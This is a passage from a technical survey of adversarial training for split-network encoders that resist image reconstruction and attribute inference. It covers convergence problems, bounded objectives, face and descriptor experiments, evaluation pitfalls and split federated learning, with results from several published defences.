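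In deep networks, an adversary trained alongside the encoder can be much less accurate than one trained after the encoder is frozen. In the scene-hiding experiments of Pittaluga and colleagues, the private classifier trained with standard GAN updates reached 51.1% accuracy for army bases and 50.1% for airport terminals, where guessing would give 50%. New classifiers trained against the frozen encoders reached 83.9% and 84.4%.

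### Simulated inverters that are too weak

An inverter can also reach its optimum and still underestimate what an attacker could recover, because its architecture is too limited. Suppose the encoder in the example, without noise, flips the sign of $n$ when $n$ lies between −1.54 and 1.54 and leaves larger values unchanged. The values inside and outside this band then contribute equal and opposite amounts to the correlation between $z$ and $n$, so the correlation is zero. The best inverter of the form $az$ has $a=0$ and an error of 1, the same as if the encoder had erased $n$. An inverter that can apply different rules inside and outside the band recovers $n$ perfectly. Training with the linear inverter also stalls at this point, because the inverter cannot improve by changing $a$, and an inverter that ignores $z$ gives the encoder no gradient.

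Li, Rakin and colleagues (2022) observed something similar with real networks in *ResSFL*, a defence for the setting where users' devices and a server train a split model together. They split VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG16, after its second layer and trained it on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They trained the encoder to lower the SSIM of the simulated inverter's reconstructions. With their smallest inverter, the measured protection was low. The SSIM stuck at a very low value during training, but attackers with better inverters could still reconstruct the images well. With the largest inverter, protection improved markedly at a privacy weight of 1.2, but the classifier lost a good deal of accuracy.

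The large inverter has six residual blocks and needs 76.2 million arithmetic operations per image, compared with 3.6 million for the smallest one and 21.5 million for the layers that run on the user's device. The extra computation matters a great deal in ResSFL's setting because the device itself would have to train the inverter. Scoring a reconstruction requires the original photo, which is supposed to stay on the device. A company that trains a classifier on its own data and ships the finished encoder does this computation once, on its own hardware.

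Joint training between devices and a server has another weakness, even if the simulated inverter is strong. The server receives features from the first epoch onwards and can store them. Li and colleagues attacked their encoder at several points during training and found little protection in the early epochs, because the encoder's resistance to inversion, like its accuracy, develops gradually. Even if the finished encoder resists inversion, it does not protect photos whose features the server saved in the first few epochs. This problem does not arise in ordinary split inference, where the user's device runs only the finished encoder.

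They addressed both problems by training a resistant encoder on a powerful machine before any user's device took part. The devices then fine-tuned the encoder with the smallest inverter, which they updated only once every five steps. A weak, infrequently updated inverter is a poor choice for building protection from scratch, but here it was used to maintain existing protection.

### More steps, restarts and ensembles

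The obvious remedy for a lagging adversary is to train it more. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2018) trained the adversary after each encoder update until it reached 95% accuracy on the training data, rather than for a fixed number of steps. Their encoder was a small filter that altered video frames so that a server could recognise what two people were doing but not who they were. Their adversary classified identities instead of reconstructing inputs, but it can fall behind in the same way.

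Every 100 iterations, they also reset the adversary to random weights and retrained it while keeping the encoder fixed. This prevents the encoder from specialising in the weaknesses of one network. They also trained up to 18 adversaries at once, and each encoder update worked against whichever adversary was most confident at the time.

The two-number example shows why several adversaries can help. With one inverter at $a=1$, another at $a=-1$, and no noise, the encoder can be scored by the smaller of their two errors. The encoder then gains nothing by flipping the sign of $n$, because the second inverter reconstructs the input perfectly from the flipped version. Between $b=-1$ and $b=1$ the score is $(1-|b|)^2$, which is highest at $b=0$. Restarting the inverter helps less here, because a freshly fitted inverter accounts for the flip but gives the encoder no gradient if its reconstruction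 is perfect.

To test the result, Wu and colleagues froze the encoder and trained ten networks that were not part of the joint training. The table gives the accuracy of the best of the ten at identifying which of 13 pairs of people appeared in a video. On the original videos, a classifier identified the pair 98.9% of the time.

| Adversaries in training | Restarts | Best new attacker | Action recognition |
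|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 73.6% | 83.2% |
| 1 | Yes | 60.5% | 81.7% |
| 18 | No | 64.2% | 82.6% |
| 18 | Yes | 50.6% | 82.3% |

Both measures helped, with little loss of accuracy in action recognition. Wu and colleagues quote 41.8% for the last setting in their text, but their full results include a 101-layer ResNet that reached 50.6%. Both figures are far above the roughly 8% expected from guessing among 13 equally common pairs. More adversaries did not always help. With 16 adversaries and restarts, the best attacker reached only 42.5%, so part of the difference between settings is probably chance.

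The gains were smaller on a harder problem, in which the encoder had to preserve 101 kinds of action while hiding attributes such as a person's occupation or state of undress. Wu and colleagues scored attackers by mean average precision, a measure of how well they detect each attribute. Using four adversaries with restarts instead of one without restarts lowered the best attacker's score from 66.7 to 62.1 for a set of 17 attributes, and from 40.7 to 34.5 for a set of seven.

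Ensembles of inverters would need much more computation than ensembles of these classifiers. A single pass through eighteen copies of ResSFL's largest inverter would take about 1.4 billion operations per image, 64 times as many as the user's layers need.

Slowing the encoder down takes less computation. Pittaluga and colleagues kept the adversary's learning rate constant and lowered the encoder's to a tenth of its starting value, in four stages over 860,000 iterations. By the end, the adversary could adapt much faster than the encoder changed. They report that this had a significant effect on how well private classifiers performed once the encoder was frozen.

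### Giving the encoder a bounded target

Several of these failures come from rewarding the encoder for any increase in the adversary's error. In the example, the frozen inverter's error is 4 at $b=-1$ and 121 at $b=-10$, so the encoder can always gain by making $b$ more negative. The usual loss for a classifier also grows without bound as the classifier becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

Wu and colleagues trained the encoder to maximise the entropy of the adversary's predictions instead of their error. Entropy is highest when the adversary assigns every answer the same probability. Their 2019 study compared this method with two established ways of solving minimax problems. Gradient reversal, which trains the encoder to raise the adversary's loss, was unstable and sensitive to the starting weights. K-Beam, which keeps several copies of the adversary and trains the encoder against the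 strongest, became less stable when the task head was added to the training. Maximising entropy was more stable and gave the best balance between privacy and action recognition.

The label-flipping update of Pittaluga and colleagues also pushes the adversary towards uncertainty. During joint training it looked slightly worse than the standard GAN update, with private classifiers reaching 52.1% accuracy for army bases and 53.6% for airport terminals. But new classifiers trained on the frozen encoder reached only 64.2% and 73.9% with label flipping, compared with 83.9% and 84.4% with the GAN update. A developer comparing adversary accuracy during training would therefore have chosen the less private method.

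Predictions about a yes-or-no attribute have an obvious point of maximum uncertainty. For reconstructions, the closest equivalent is the mean image, which an inverter produces when the features carry no information about the input. With this target, the encoder in the noiseless example would minimise the squared distance between the estimate $az$ and the mean of $n$, which is zero. That distance averages $a^2b^2$, and its derivative with respect to $b$ is $2a^2b$. At $a=b=1$ the derivative is 2, so even a perfect inverter now provides a gradient. Gradient descent moves $b$ towards zero from either side, and the encoder no longer gains by flipping the sign of $b$.

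Noise is still necessary because gradient steps may bring $b$ down to 0.001 without making it exactly zero, and an attacker could then multiply the feature by a thousand and recover $n$. With noise at $v=0.01$, the same value of $b$ leaves even the best inverter with an error of 0.9999. A bounded target also doesn't help when the inverter is weak. In the sign-flipping band example, the weak inverter already outputs the mean, so the encoder meets its target while sending $n$ in full.

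### Keeping the encoder from collapsing

The classification loss is meant to stop the encoder from producing the same output for every image, but it may not reverse such a collapse once it happens. If all the units in a layer become inactive, no gradient passes back through them, and the encoder stops learning from both the classification loss and the adversary.

Pittaluga and colleagues tested several safeguards in a setting with no task head, where the only other requirement was that each output have a variance of 1. They tried to enforce this with normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to a fixed mean and variance. With normalisation only at the end of the encoder, every output violated the requirement. Ordinary batch normalisation after each layer left 75% of the outputs constant across photos. It pools all positions in the image when computing the mean and variance, so the encoder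 could satisfy it by producing one value in the corner and another in the centre, the same for every photo.

Normalising each position separately closed that loophole, but 90% of the outputs still had a variance below 0.5. The encoder met the requirement only when the researchers also removed the learnable offsets that could switch units off permanently. With both changes, training was stable in all their experiments. Stable here means that the encoder keeps transmitting something, which is little evidence of how much a new attacker could recover.

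### Calculating the best adversary

If the adversary is simple enough, a formula can replace its training. Sadeghi and colleagues did this for linear adversaries and obtained the globally best linear encoder through an eigenvalue calculation, with no alternating steps. In the two-number example, with a squared-error loss for predicting the label as +1 or −1, this method keeps each number only if its squared correlation with the label exceeds the privacy weight. The squared correlation of $s$ is $2/\pi$, or about 0.64, so the encoder keeps $s$ as long as the privacy weight is below 0.64. The other number, $n$, has no correlation with the label, so any positive weight removes it entirely.

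A kernel version first passes the data through a fixed nonlinear transformation and then solves the same linear problem. The researchers tested it on face photos taken under five lighting directions, where the encoder had to preserve the person's identity and hide the lighting. A new adversary guessed the direction correctly 20% of the time, which is chance. Adversaries were correct 40% to 57% of the time against earlier deep-network methods. Identity accuracy was 86%, compared with 85% to 89% for those methods.

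On CIFAR-100, Sadeghi and colleagues designed the encoder against a linear adversary, then attacked it with two-layer networks trained after the encoder was fixed. The kernel version held up about as well as encoders trained adversarially with deep networks. Their attempts to solve the same problem by gradient steps were "highly unstable" with all the settings and optimisers they tried. This supports the view that some of the trouble comes from the optimisation rather than the aim. However, lighting directions and class labels are much smaller targets than a whole photo. The kernel computation also grows with the cube of the number of training images, so large datasets need an approximation.

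*Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers* (2021) uses kernel ridge regression for both the adversary and the task predictor. A formula gives the lowest regularised error that each can reach on any set of features. The formula is differentiable, so gradients can pass through it to train the encoder. The paper argues that such adversaries can be stronger than the shallow networks common in earlier work.

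Ridge regression penalises large coefficients. In the example, this penalty has the same form as the noise term $a^2v$, so it gives the encoder a usable gradient even when the features contain no noise. But at $b=0.1$ with a penalty weight of 0.01, the regularised error is 0.5, while an attacker who drops the penalty can recover $n$ exactly.

When no formula gives the attacker's best response, the defender can try to account for how the attacker will respond to each change in the features. *Crafter* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) does this, partly because earlier defences of this kind could not guarantee that the simulated attacker was the worst case when training ended. Crafter alters the features of individual photos instead of training the encoder. It simulates an attacker who searches a face generator for the face whose features match best, then calculates how that match would shift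 if the features changed slightly. Crafter then adjusts the features to make the attacker's result look more like an average face, which is again a bounded target.

This calculation would not help with the original minimax objective, where the encoder and the inverter use the same reconstruction error with opposite signs. Once the inverter is at its optimum, a small change in its weights has no first-order effect on that error, so accounting for its response adds nothing to the encoder's gradient. In the noiseless example, the gradient would still be zero at $ab=1$. The method helps in Crafter because the attacker and the defender have different objectives. The attacker tries to match the features, while the defender compares the resulting faces with average ones.

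## Experiments on faces and other images

Researchers can test a finished encoder whether or not its training converged. They freeze it, train an attacking inverter on its features, and compare the reconstructions with those from an encoder trained without the privacy term. The people who proposed the defence ran most of these tests, mainly on photos of faces.

### Forty attributes at once

In Xiao and colleagues' main experiment, the encoder had to support predictions of all 40 CelebA attributes, and about 2,600 photos were kept for testing. The attacker had black-box access and the same 40,000 public photos that the simulated inverter trained on. But the attacking inverter also had the same architecture as the simulated one, which favoured the defence.

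Many of the attributes are rare, so plain accuracy would mislead. If 2% of the people are bald, a classifier that always answers "not bald" is right 98% of the time. The team used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) instead:

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

$TP$ and $TN$ count the correct "yes" and "no" answers, and $FP$ and $FN$ count the wrong ones. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores 0. The task score is the average over the 40 attributes.

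To measure privacy, the team computed two similarities using OpenFace, a face-recognition network that turns a photo into a list of numbers describing the face. *Face similarity* compares the description of the original photo with that of the reconstruction. *Feature similarity* compares the original photo's description with one that an attacker's network predicts directly from the encoder's features. Both are cosine similarities, where 1 means the two descriptions point in the same direction.

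| Attacking inverter's loss | Encoder | Task score | Face similarity | Feature similarity | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel error | Undefended | 0.641 | 0.551 | 0.835 | 0.231 |
| Pixel error | Defended | 0.612 | 0.515 | 0.574 | 0.221 |
| Pixel error and GAN loss | Undefended | 0.641 | 0.585 | 0.835 | 0.240 |
| Pixel error and GAN loss | Defended | 0.612 | 0.513 | 0.574 | 0.277 |

The defence lowered the task score by 0.029. It reduced feature similarity substantially but face similarity only slightly. Neither similarity can be expected to reach zero, because a face recogniser assigns some similarity to most pairs of faces. In a later experiment, an encoder whose attribute predictions were no better than chance still scored 0.294 for face similarity and 0.374 for feature similarity. If those values are roughly the lowest achievable, the defence achieved more than half of the possible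 reduction in feature similarity but only 14% to 25% of the possible reduction in face similarity. The undefended reconstructions were already poor, which left less room to reduce face similarity.

SSIM rose from 0.240 to 0.277 against the inverter trained with a GAN loss. A rise would normally mean weaker protection, but the differences are probably too small to interpret. An inverter with no informative input scored 0.276 on a different set of aligned faces (see the first section), so all four SSIM values may be close to what an attacker would get by drawing a generic face.

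Xiao and colleagues also gave the attacker 10,000 extra photos from MS-Celeb-1M, another celebrity collection. Feature similarity rose from 0.574 to 0.633 for the defended encoder and from 0.835 to 0.864 for the undefended one, so the extra data helped the attacker more against the defended encoder. When the encoder also trained on extra photos, feature similarity fell back to 0.591. The researchers concluded that more training data for the encoder improves privacy, but only the feature similarity supports this, because face similarity rose from 0.541 to 0.550.

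### Why an encoder for one attribute leaks less

An undefended encoder trained only to detect smiles had a face similarity of 0.460 and a feature similarity of 0.494. Its reconstructions looked like an average face that was either smiling or not. Adding the defence lowered the two scores only slightly, to 0.424 and 0.489, and the MCC for smiling rose from 0.851 to 0.862.

Ordinary classification training rewards only features that help separate the classes. Features used to predict 40 attributes must convey hair colour, glasses, face shape and so on, which together come close to a description of the person. Predicting a smile requires only one yes-or-no answer, and a deep encoder discards most other detail by its last layer. Xiao and colleagues saw this when they plotted the features in two dimensions. The undefended 40-attribute encoder kept people with and without glasses apart, while the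 smile encoder mixed them together.

A developer who needs only one attribute may therefore protect photos better by training an encoder for that attribute alone than by defending a broader one. The undefended smile encoder's feature similarity was 0.494, lower than the defended 40-attribute encoder's 0.574. However, this benefit depends on splitting the network at a late layer, because early layers keep much more of the photo whatever the task. A phone may be able to run only the early layers.

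### Raising the perceptual weight

In the main comparison, Xiao and colleagues penalised the encoder only through pixel error. In a second experiment, they kept that penalty at a weight of 1 and added the perceptual loss with increasing weight. Here they trained the inverters with a perceptual loss too.

| Perceptual weight | Task score | Face similarity | Feature similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.631 | 0.631 | 0.862 |
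| 1 | 0.582 | 0.575 | 0.710 |
| 2 | 0.455 | 0.545 | 0.604 |
| 3 | 0.417 | 0.528 | 0.568 |
| 4 | 0.311 | 0.507 | 0.542 |
| 5 | 0.255 | 0.502 | 0.530 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.294 | 0.374 |

Raising the weight from 0 to 1 reduces the task score the least, by 0.049, and lowers face similarity by 0.056. Raising it from 1 to 2 reduces the task score by 0.127 but lowers face similarity by only 0.030. At a weight of 5, the classifier has lost more than half of its task score, and the reconstructions are still well above the floor. Face similarity drops sharply only between 5 and 10, where the features stop being useful for the task at all.

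The result at a weight of 0 is puzzling. That encoder trained against pixel error alone, like the defended encoder in the main comparison, yet its feature similarity was higher than even the undefended encoder's (0.862 against 0.835). A stronger attacking inverter could explain the high face similarity but not the high feature similarity, because the feature attack does not use that inverter. The encoder also trained against a different simulated inverter. Xiao and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. They report no undefended encoder for this set-up, so the sweep shows what is lost as privacy increases, but not how much any of these weights improves on no defence.

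### Splitting the network earlier

Xiao and colleagues tested six split points, training a defended and an undefended network for each.

| Split after | Face similarity, undefended | Face similarity, defended | Task score, undefended | Task score, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv1 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Conv2 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Conv3 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Conv4 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
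| Average pooling | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Final layer | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

At the first split, the defence lowered face similarity from 0.98 to 0.36 without reducing task performance. The defended features also looked safer there than at any later split, which is suspicious because later layers compute everything from the first layer's output and so cannot contain information about the photo that the first layer's features lack. The defended first-layer network still predicted the 40 attributes, so its later layers must have contained a good deal of information about each face. An attacker with the task head could compute those later features from the intercepted ones and invert them instead.

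The inverter's size probably accounts for much of the result. Xiao and colleagues made each inverter a mirror image of its encoder, so earlier splits had smaller inverters, and the inverter for the first split would have a single layer. Such an inverter can reverse the first layer of an ordinary network, but an encoder trained to defeat it may only need to rearrange the features in a simple way. The experiment shows that the defence beats a very small inverter at early splits, but it is much weaker evidence about an attacker who uses a larger one.

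Another measure was how well the features separate different people. It divides the variance between people by the variance among photos of the same person, so lower is better for privacy. The ratio fell from 1.96 to 0.28 at the first split and also fell at the next four. For the final layer, the paper lists a fall from 2.58 to 1.49, but those two figures are the inverse of the ratio. The variances printed beside them give a rise from 0.39 to 0.67. The main comparison used this split, so the defence seems to have made people easier to tell apart there on this measure, even though feature similarity fell.

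### *DeepObfuscator* against unfamiliar inverters

*DeepObfuscator* splits its network early, so an undefended encoder leaks almost everything. In the main test on CelebA, the classifier had to detect smiles while hiding the face and the person's gender. The average MS-SSIM of the reconstructions fell from 0.9458 to 0.3175. For comparison, adding strong random noise to the photo itself gave 0.7263. The paper reports that task accuracy fell by about 2%.

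The researchers also trained three inverters with architectures that the encoder had not trained against. Two were based on U-Net, a network with shortcuts between its early and late layers, and one on ResNet. They scored 0.3123, 0.3095 and 0.3169, all slightly worse for the attacker than the mirrored inverter's 0.3175. Testing several architectures gives better evidence than testing one. But the four scores are so close that they may be what an inverter would get on CelebA without using the features, and the paper doesn't report that baseline.

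Judging by its PSNR, the mirrored inverter was probably far from the best possible. The PSNR was 6.32 decibels for the defended encoder, compared with 27.81 for the undefended one. On a 0–1 pixel scale, 6.32 decibels corresponds to an MSE of about 0.23. A plain mid-grey picture has an MSE of at most 0.25, and much less on ordinary photos. The average-looking faces that Xiao and colleagues obtained at their highest perceptual weight had a PSNR of 12.9 on the same collection, which means less than a quarter of the squared error. An attacker could have improved the PSNR by ignoring the features and submitting an average face. Part of the reason may be that the inverter was trained to maximise MS-SSIM rather than to reduce pixel error.

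A test with people avoids having to choose a score. Forty participants each looked at ten reconstructions and, for each one, picked which of four photos showed the same person. They were right 28% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With 400 answers, that difference could be due to chance. However, the study covers only ten reconstructions, and a face-recognition network might detect traces that people miss.

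### Attributes that survive a failed reconstruction

When the *DeepObfuscator* encoder was trained only against the inverter, gender could still be inferred from the reconstructions with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 97.36% from undefended features. Blocking reconstruction therefore did little to block attribute inference.

The encoder gets very little reward for removing gender, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that half of the photos show men and half show women, and that the average male and female faces differ by 0.1 at every pixel on a 0–1 scale. An inverter that can recover only the person's gender can output the average face for that gender instead of the overall average, which lowers its MSE by $0.05^2 = 0.0025$. Outputting an average face on CelebA gives an MSE of about 0.05, so hiding gender completely would raise the reconstruction error by only about 5%. The classification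 loss may also reward keeping gender if it helps to predict the task label. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge a similar leak in their results, where skin colour in an otherwise unrecognisable reconstruction could still indicate ethnicity.

Adding the attribute adversary lowered gender accuracy to 58.85%, with smile detection at 91.53%. Raising that adversary's weight from 1 to 10 lowered gender accuracy to 55.85% and smile detection to 89.52%. The protection weakened when the classifier had to detect high cheekbones as well as smiles, with gender accuracy rising to 63.96%. These attributes are all visible in the same parts of the face, so features that serve more tasks reveal more about gender.

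*DeepObfuscator* describes 58.85% as random guessing, which is about right for CelebA, where roughly 58% of the photos show women. The reported gender accuracy of 56% to 60% on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a smaller collection, is harder to accept because about three-quarters of its photos show men. Unless the researchers balanced the test photos, an attacker who always answered "man" would have done much better than their adversary. Accuracy below that of a constant guess suggests that the adversary was confidently wrong, the problem that Pittaluga and colleagues had found with this kind of loss. It also suggests that a newly trained classifier could recover some of the lost accuracy.

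An encoder trained on CelebA photos to keep hair colour and hide gender also worked on LFW, a collection it had not trained on. Gender classification accuracy on LFW was 53.74%, and black hair was detected 94.79% of the time, about the same as with an encoder trained on LFW itself. In a test on tweets, the same approach lowered the accuracy of inferring a writer's dialect, which stood in for race, from 79.86% to 52.78%. Accuracy in detecting whether a tweet mentions another user, the intended task, hardly changed.

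### The Privacy Adversarial Network and the cost on a phone

Liu and colleagues tested the Privacy Adversarial Network on digits, everyday objects, sounds, motion data and drivers. They trained new attackers on each finished encoder, tried several inverter architectures, and reported results for the strongest. These attackers did about as well as the simulated ones, which suggests that the simulated ones had adapted well to the encoder during training.

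They also tried the system in a phone app that recognises what a driver is doing, using 80 photos of 10 drivers. With ordinary features, the app was right 96.1% of the time, and an attacker could identify the driver with 65.6% accuracy. With defended features, the app's accuracy rose to 99.1% and the attacker's fell to 23.1%. The reconstruction error rose from 0.035 to 0.163 on a logarithmic scale where the raw photo scores zero.

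Liu and colleagues found that defended features were at least as accurate as ordinary ones on all six tasks. They reason that removing irrelevant detail helps the classifier generalise to new data. Neither Xiao and colleagues nor *DeepObfuscator* found such a gain in their main comparisons. In the driver app, a gain of three percentage points amounts to two or three photos.

It is hard to say which of the two systems protects better, because *DeepObfuscator* compares them directly only through example pictures, and their separate results are based on different networks and scores.

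A defended encoder takes no more computation to run than an undefended one of the same design, because the inverter stays on the developer's machines. *DeepObfuscator*'s encoder took 101 to 105 milliseconds per photo on two Google Pixel phones and occupied 5.6 megabytes. The smaller encoders of Liu and colleagues took between 26 and 102 milliseconds on a Xiaomi phone. Both papers report only a few thousandths of a joule per input. At that rate, *DeepObfuscator*'s encoder would draw about 27 milliwatts on average, far less than a phone processor normally uses under load, so the energy figures are probably too low.

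*DeepObfuscator* describes a practical limit of the whole approach. The developer has to know the task before training the encoder. If the app later needs to detect something else, the encoder may have discarded the relevant information, and the developer has to train it again from scratch and send it to every phone.

### Descriptors that match places but hide the scene

A phone can find its location by comparing a photo with a stored map of a building or city. It finds up to a few thousand distinctive points in the photo, such as the corners of windows, and summarises the area around each one as a *descriptor*, a list of perhaps 128 numbers. A server matches the descriptors to those in the map. An inverter can rebuild much of the photo from the descriptors and their positions.

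*NinjaDesc* (Ng, Kim and colleagues, 2021) applied adversarial training to this problem. The researchers left existing descriptors unchanged and passed them through a small added network that acts as the encoder. They trained this network to keep descriptors of the same spot close together and those of different spots apart, while making a simulated inverter fail. To test privacy, they trained a new inverter from scratch on the finished descriptors. The table gives results for SOSNet, a learned descriptor, on photos of landmarks. The matching score is the mean average precision on a standard benchmark.

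| Privacy weight | SSIM | PSNR | Image matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original descriptor | 0.596 | 17.9 | 52.77 |
| 0.001 | 0.566 | 18.0 | 49.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.569 | 16.8 | 48.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.527 | 17.8 | 48.87 |
| 1.0 | 0.385 | 13.4 | 48.04 |
| 2.5 | 0.349 | 12.0 | 47.35 |

Most of the drop in matching performance appears at a weight of 0.001, where there is almost no protection, so it seems to come from inserting the extra network. Raising the weight to 2.5 lowered performance by only another 1.7 points and made the reconstructions much worse. On two easier matching tests, the total drop at a weight of 2.5 was about 2 points. The trade-off is better than for faces with 40 attributes, presumably because recognising the same corner in two photos requires less of the information that makes a picture legible.

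In daylight, the system found the camera's position almost as accurately as before. With SOSNet at the highest weight, the share of photos placed within 25 centimetres and 2 degrees fell from 85.1% to 84.6% in daylight and from 49.2% to 45.0% at night. The largest losses came with SIFT, an older hand-designed descriptor. In one night-time setting, the share placed within 5 metres and 10 degrees fell from 74.3% to 57.1%. The paper describes the overall drop as small, but the night-time losses might matter to someone who relies on the system after dark.

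Ng and colleagues also attacked the descriptors with an inverter of a different design, based on ResNet-50. At a weight of 2.5, it reached an SSIM of 0.380, compared with 0.349 for the architecture used in training. At a weight of 1, the scores were 0.427 and 0.385, respectively. The two designs scored almost the same on undefended descriptors, so the encoder seems to have adapted somewhat to the inverter it trained against. This effect was not apparent in *DeepObfuscator*'s test.

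In the supplement, Ng and colleagues tried an attack that needs no new inverter. It replaces each protected descriptor with a similar one from a database of 128,000 and inverts the result. The reconstructions were poor because the added network maps descriptors into a new space, where distances to the original descriptors barely reflect similarity. An inverter trained on the protected descriptors is a stronger test because it can learn the new space.

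The defence does not hide the positions of the points, which alone can outline a scene. In one example photo, venetian blinds remained visible because the points on them were dense. Kocour, Sattler and colleagues (2026) note in *DescOver* that later work has recovered images from adversarially trained descriptors.

### What the authors' own tests can show

Researchers who propose a defence also choose the attacker, the score and the competing methods used to evaluate it. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) examined how such evaluations can go wrong for a different attack, membership inference, in which the attacker guesses whether a particular example was in a model's training data. Their stronger tests of five published defences revealed about ten times as much leakage as the usual evaluation. The gap may differ for reconstruction,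 but the causes they identified are also present in the experiments above.

One cause is averaging. Aerni and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a "defence" fully exposes one person and protects everyone else, yet passes an evaluation based on averages if the dataset is large enough. The reconstruction papers also report average similarities. If *DeepObfuscator*'s encoder let an attacker recover one photo in a hundred perfectly, the average MS-SSIM would rise only from 0.3175 to about 0.324. People with unusual faces or backgrounds could be much less protected than average, and none of these papers reports its worst cases.

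Another problem is an attacker that is too weak or does not adapt to the defence. Retraining the inverter on the finished encoder is a basic form of adaptation, and trying new architectures goes further. Xiao and colleagues used only the architecture that the encoder had trained against, while the other three teams tried several. All these inverters predate the generative ones that Perera and colleagues, among others, have built.

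Aerni and colleagues found that researchers often compare their defence with a provably private method set to add so much noise that the model becomes inaccurate. *DeepObfuscator*'s comparison has a similar weakness. One baseline, which compresses ordinary features and adds noise to them, protected private attributes better than adversarial training did, but at a task accuracy the paper calls unacceptable. A fairer comparison would lower the noise until both methods were equally accurate, then measure which leaked less.

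The most dependable privacy findings are the unfavourable ones, such as the 93.7% accuracy in predicting gender after reconstruction had failed. A successful attack proves that the features leak, but a failed one may only reflect the attacker's limits. The measurements of task accuracy are also fairly dependable, because they do not rely on how well anyone simulated an attacker.

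## Experiments in which clients and a server train the model together

A developer with its own photos can train an encoder in private and release it once it's finished. Hospitals that want to build a shared classifier from patient scans can't do this, because no single party may collect the scans. They can instead train a split model together, but then the server receives features throughout training.

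### What the server sees during training

In *split federated learning*, every client holds a copy of the encoder and the server holds the task head. For each batch, a client computes the features and sends them to the server with the labels. The server updates the task head and returns the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, which the client uses to update its encoder. At the start of each epoch, the server averages the clients' encoders and sends them the average. In ordinary federated learning, each client trains the whole network. With the VGG-11 classifier that Li and colleagues used for ResSFL, splitting the network reduces a client's arithmetic to 14% of what training the whole network would require.

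The savings come with more exposure. The server averages the encoder's weights, so it has them as well as the features and can train an inverter at any time. A defence therefore has to work from the first epoch. *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Heterogeneity-aware Split Federated Learning via Probabilistic Masking* (2025) points out that an attacker can also combine the features with the clients' weight updates in a single attack.

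ResSFL assumes that the server is curious but follows the protocol. Because the server computes the gradients that train the encoder, a dishonest one could send gradients that reward easily inverted features, much like the malicious developer who trains a classifier and an inverter to cooperate. Li and colleagues exclude this case, arguing that such a server could neutralise any defence.

### Bottlenecks and transferred resistance

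In ResSFL, an *expert* (one powerful client or a third party) first trains an encoder against the largest simulated inverter on a public task such as CIFAR-10.

The encoder also has a *bottleneck*, a pair of convolutional layers. The first reduces the number of channels and the second restores it. After two layers of VGG-11, the features of a CIFAR photo have 128 channels of 8 by 8 values, or 8,192 numbers, more than twice the 3,072 in the photo. A bottleneck of eight channels reduces this to 512. Without a bottleneck, training against the large inverter gave good protection only with a considerable loss of accuracy. With eight channels, the expert's encoder raised the MSE above the researchers' target of 0.02 and still classified over 90% of CIFAR-10 photos correctly. Perhaps the bottleneck leaves the encoder less room for details that the simulated inverter misses but another inverter could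 find.

The clients then start from the expert's encoder and train on their own task, a step called *resistance transfer*. They update the encoder at a quarter of the learning rate used for the rest of the network. They train against a small, infrequently updated inverter, which adds 27% to the number of arithmetic operations a client performs.

To test the defence, Li and colleagues trained inverters of four sizes on a validation set and reported results for the most successful one. With two clients training on CIFAR-100 and an expert trained on CIFAR-10, the defence raised the reconstruction MSE from 0.005 to 0.050 and lowered accuracy from 68.5% to 67.5%. The MSE stayed above 0.02 at every epoch they attacked. With 100 clients, a tenth of whom took part in each round, the MSE was 0.046 and accuracy was 65.8%.

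Other pairs of tasks went less well:

| Expert's task | Clients' task | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, ResSFL | MSE, ResSFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 68.5% | 67.5% | 0.050 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 96.1% | 96.0% | 0.045 |
| CIFAR-10 | FaceScrub (faces) | 82.2% | 65.2% | 0.021 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.6% | 99.4% | 0.003 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 96.1% | 95.8% | 0.039 |
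| CIFAR-100 | FaceScrub | 82.2% | 67.8% | 0.021 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 91.9% | 90.8% | 0.005 |

On FaceScrub, a dataset of faces, which are the obvious application, the classifier lost 17 points of accuracy to reach an MSE just above the target. Most of that loss came from starting with an encoder trained on CIFAR-10. When the clients fine-tuned that encoder slowly without an inverter, accuracy was still only 68.1%. The encoder had probably learned to discard much of what distinguishes one face from another, because CIFAR-10 doesn't require it.

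The failure on CIFAR-10 has a different cause. Even when the clients froze the expert's CIFAR-100 encoder, the MSE on CIFAR-10 was only 0.006, so fine-tuning was not to blame. Li and colleagues conclude that CIFAR-10 is harder to protect than CIFAR-100, and that resistance transfers from a hard task to an easy one but not from an easy task to a hard one. This is a problem for clients, who would need to know in advance which public task is harder than their own.

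Accuracy also falls more when the clients are weak devices. When they ran only the first layer of VGG-11, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell 16 points to 52.3%, because reaching the target required a bottleneck of a single channel. ResNet-20 split after its second layer lost nearly 13 points. MobileNet-V2, which was designed for phones, lost only half a point when split after its third layer, with an MSE of 0.037.

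### How much an MSE of 0.050 hides

Guessing the mean colour gives an MSE of 0.063 on CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100 has similar photos. By this measure, 0.050 is strong protection, since the inverter did only a little better than a guess that ignores the features. The target of 0.02 is far less demanding, at about a third of the MSE from guessing the mean colour.

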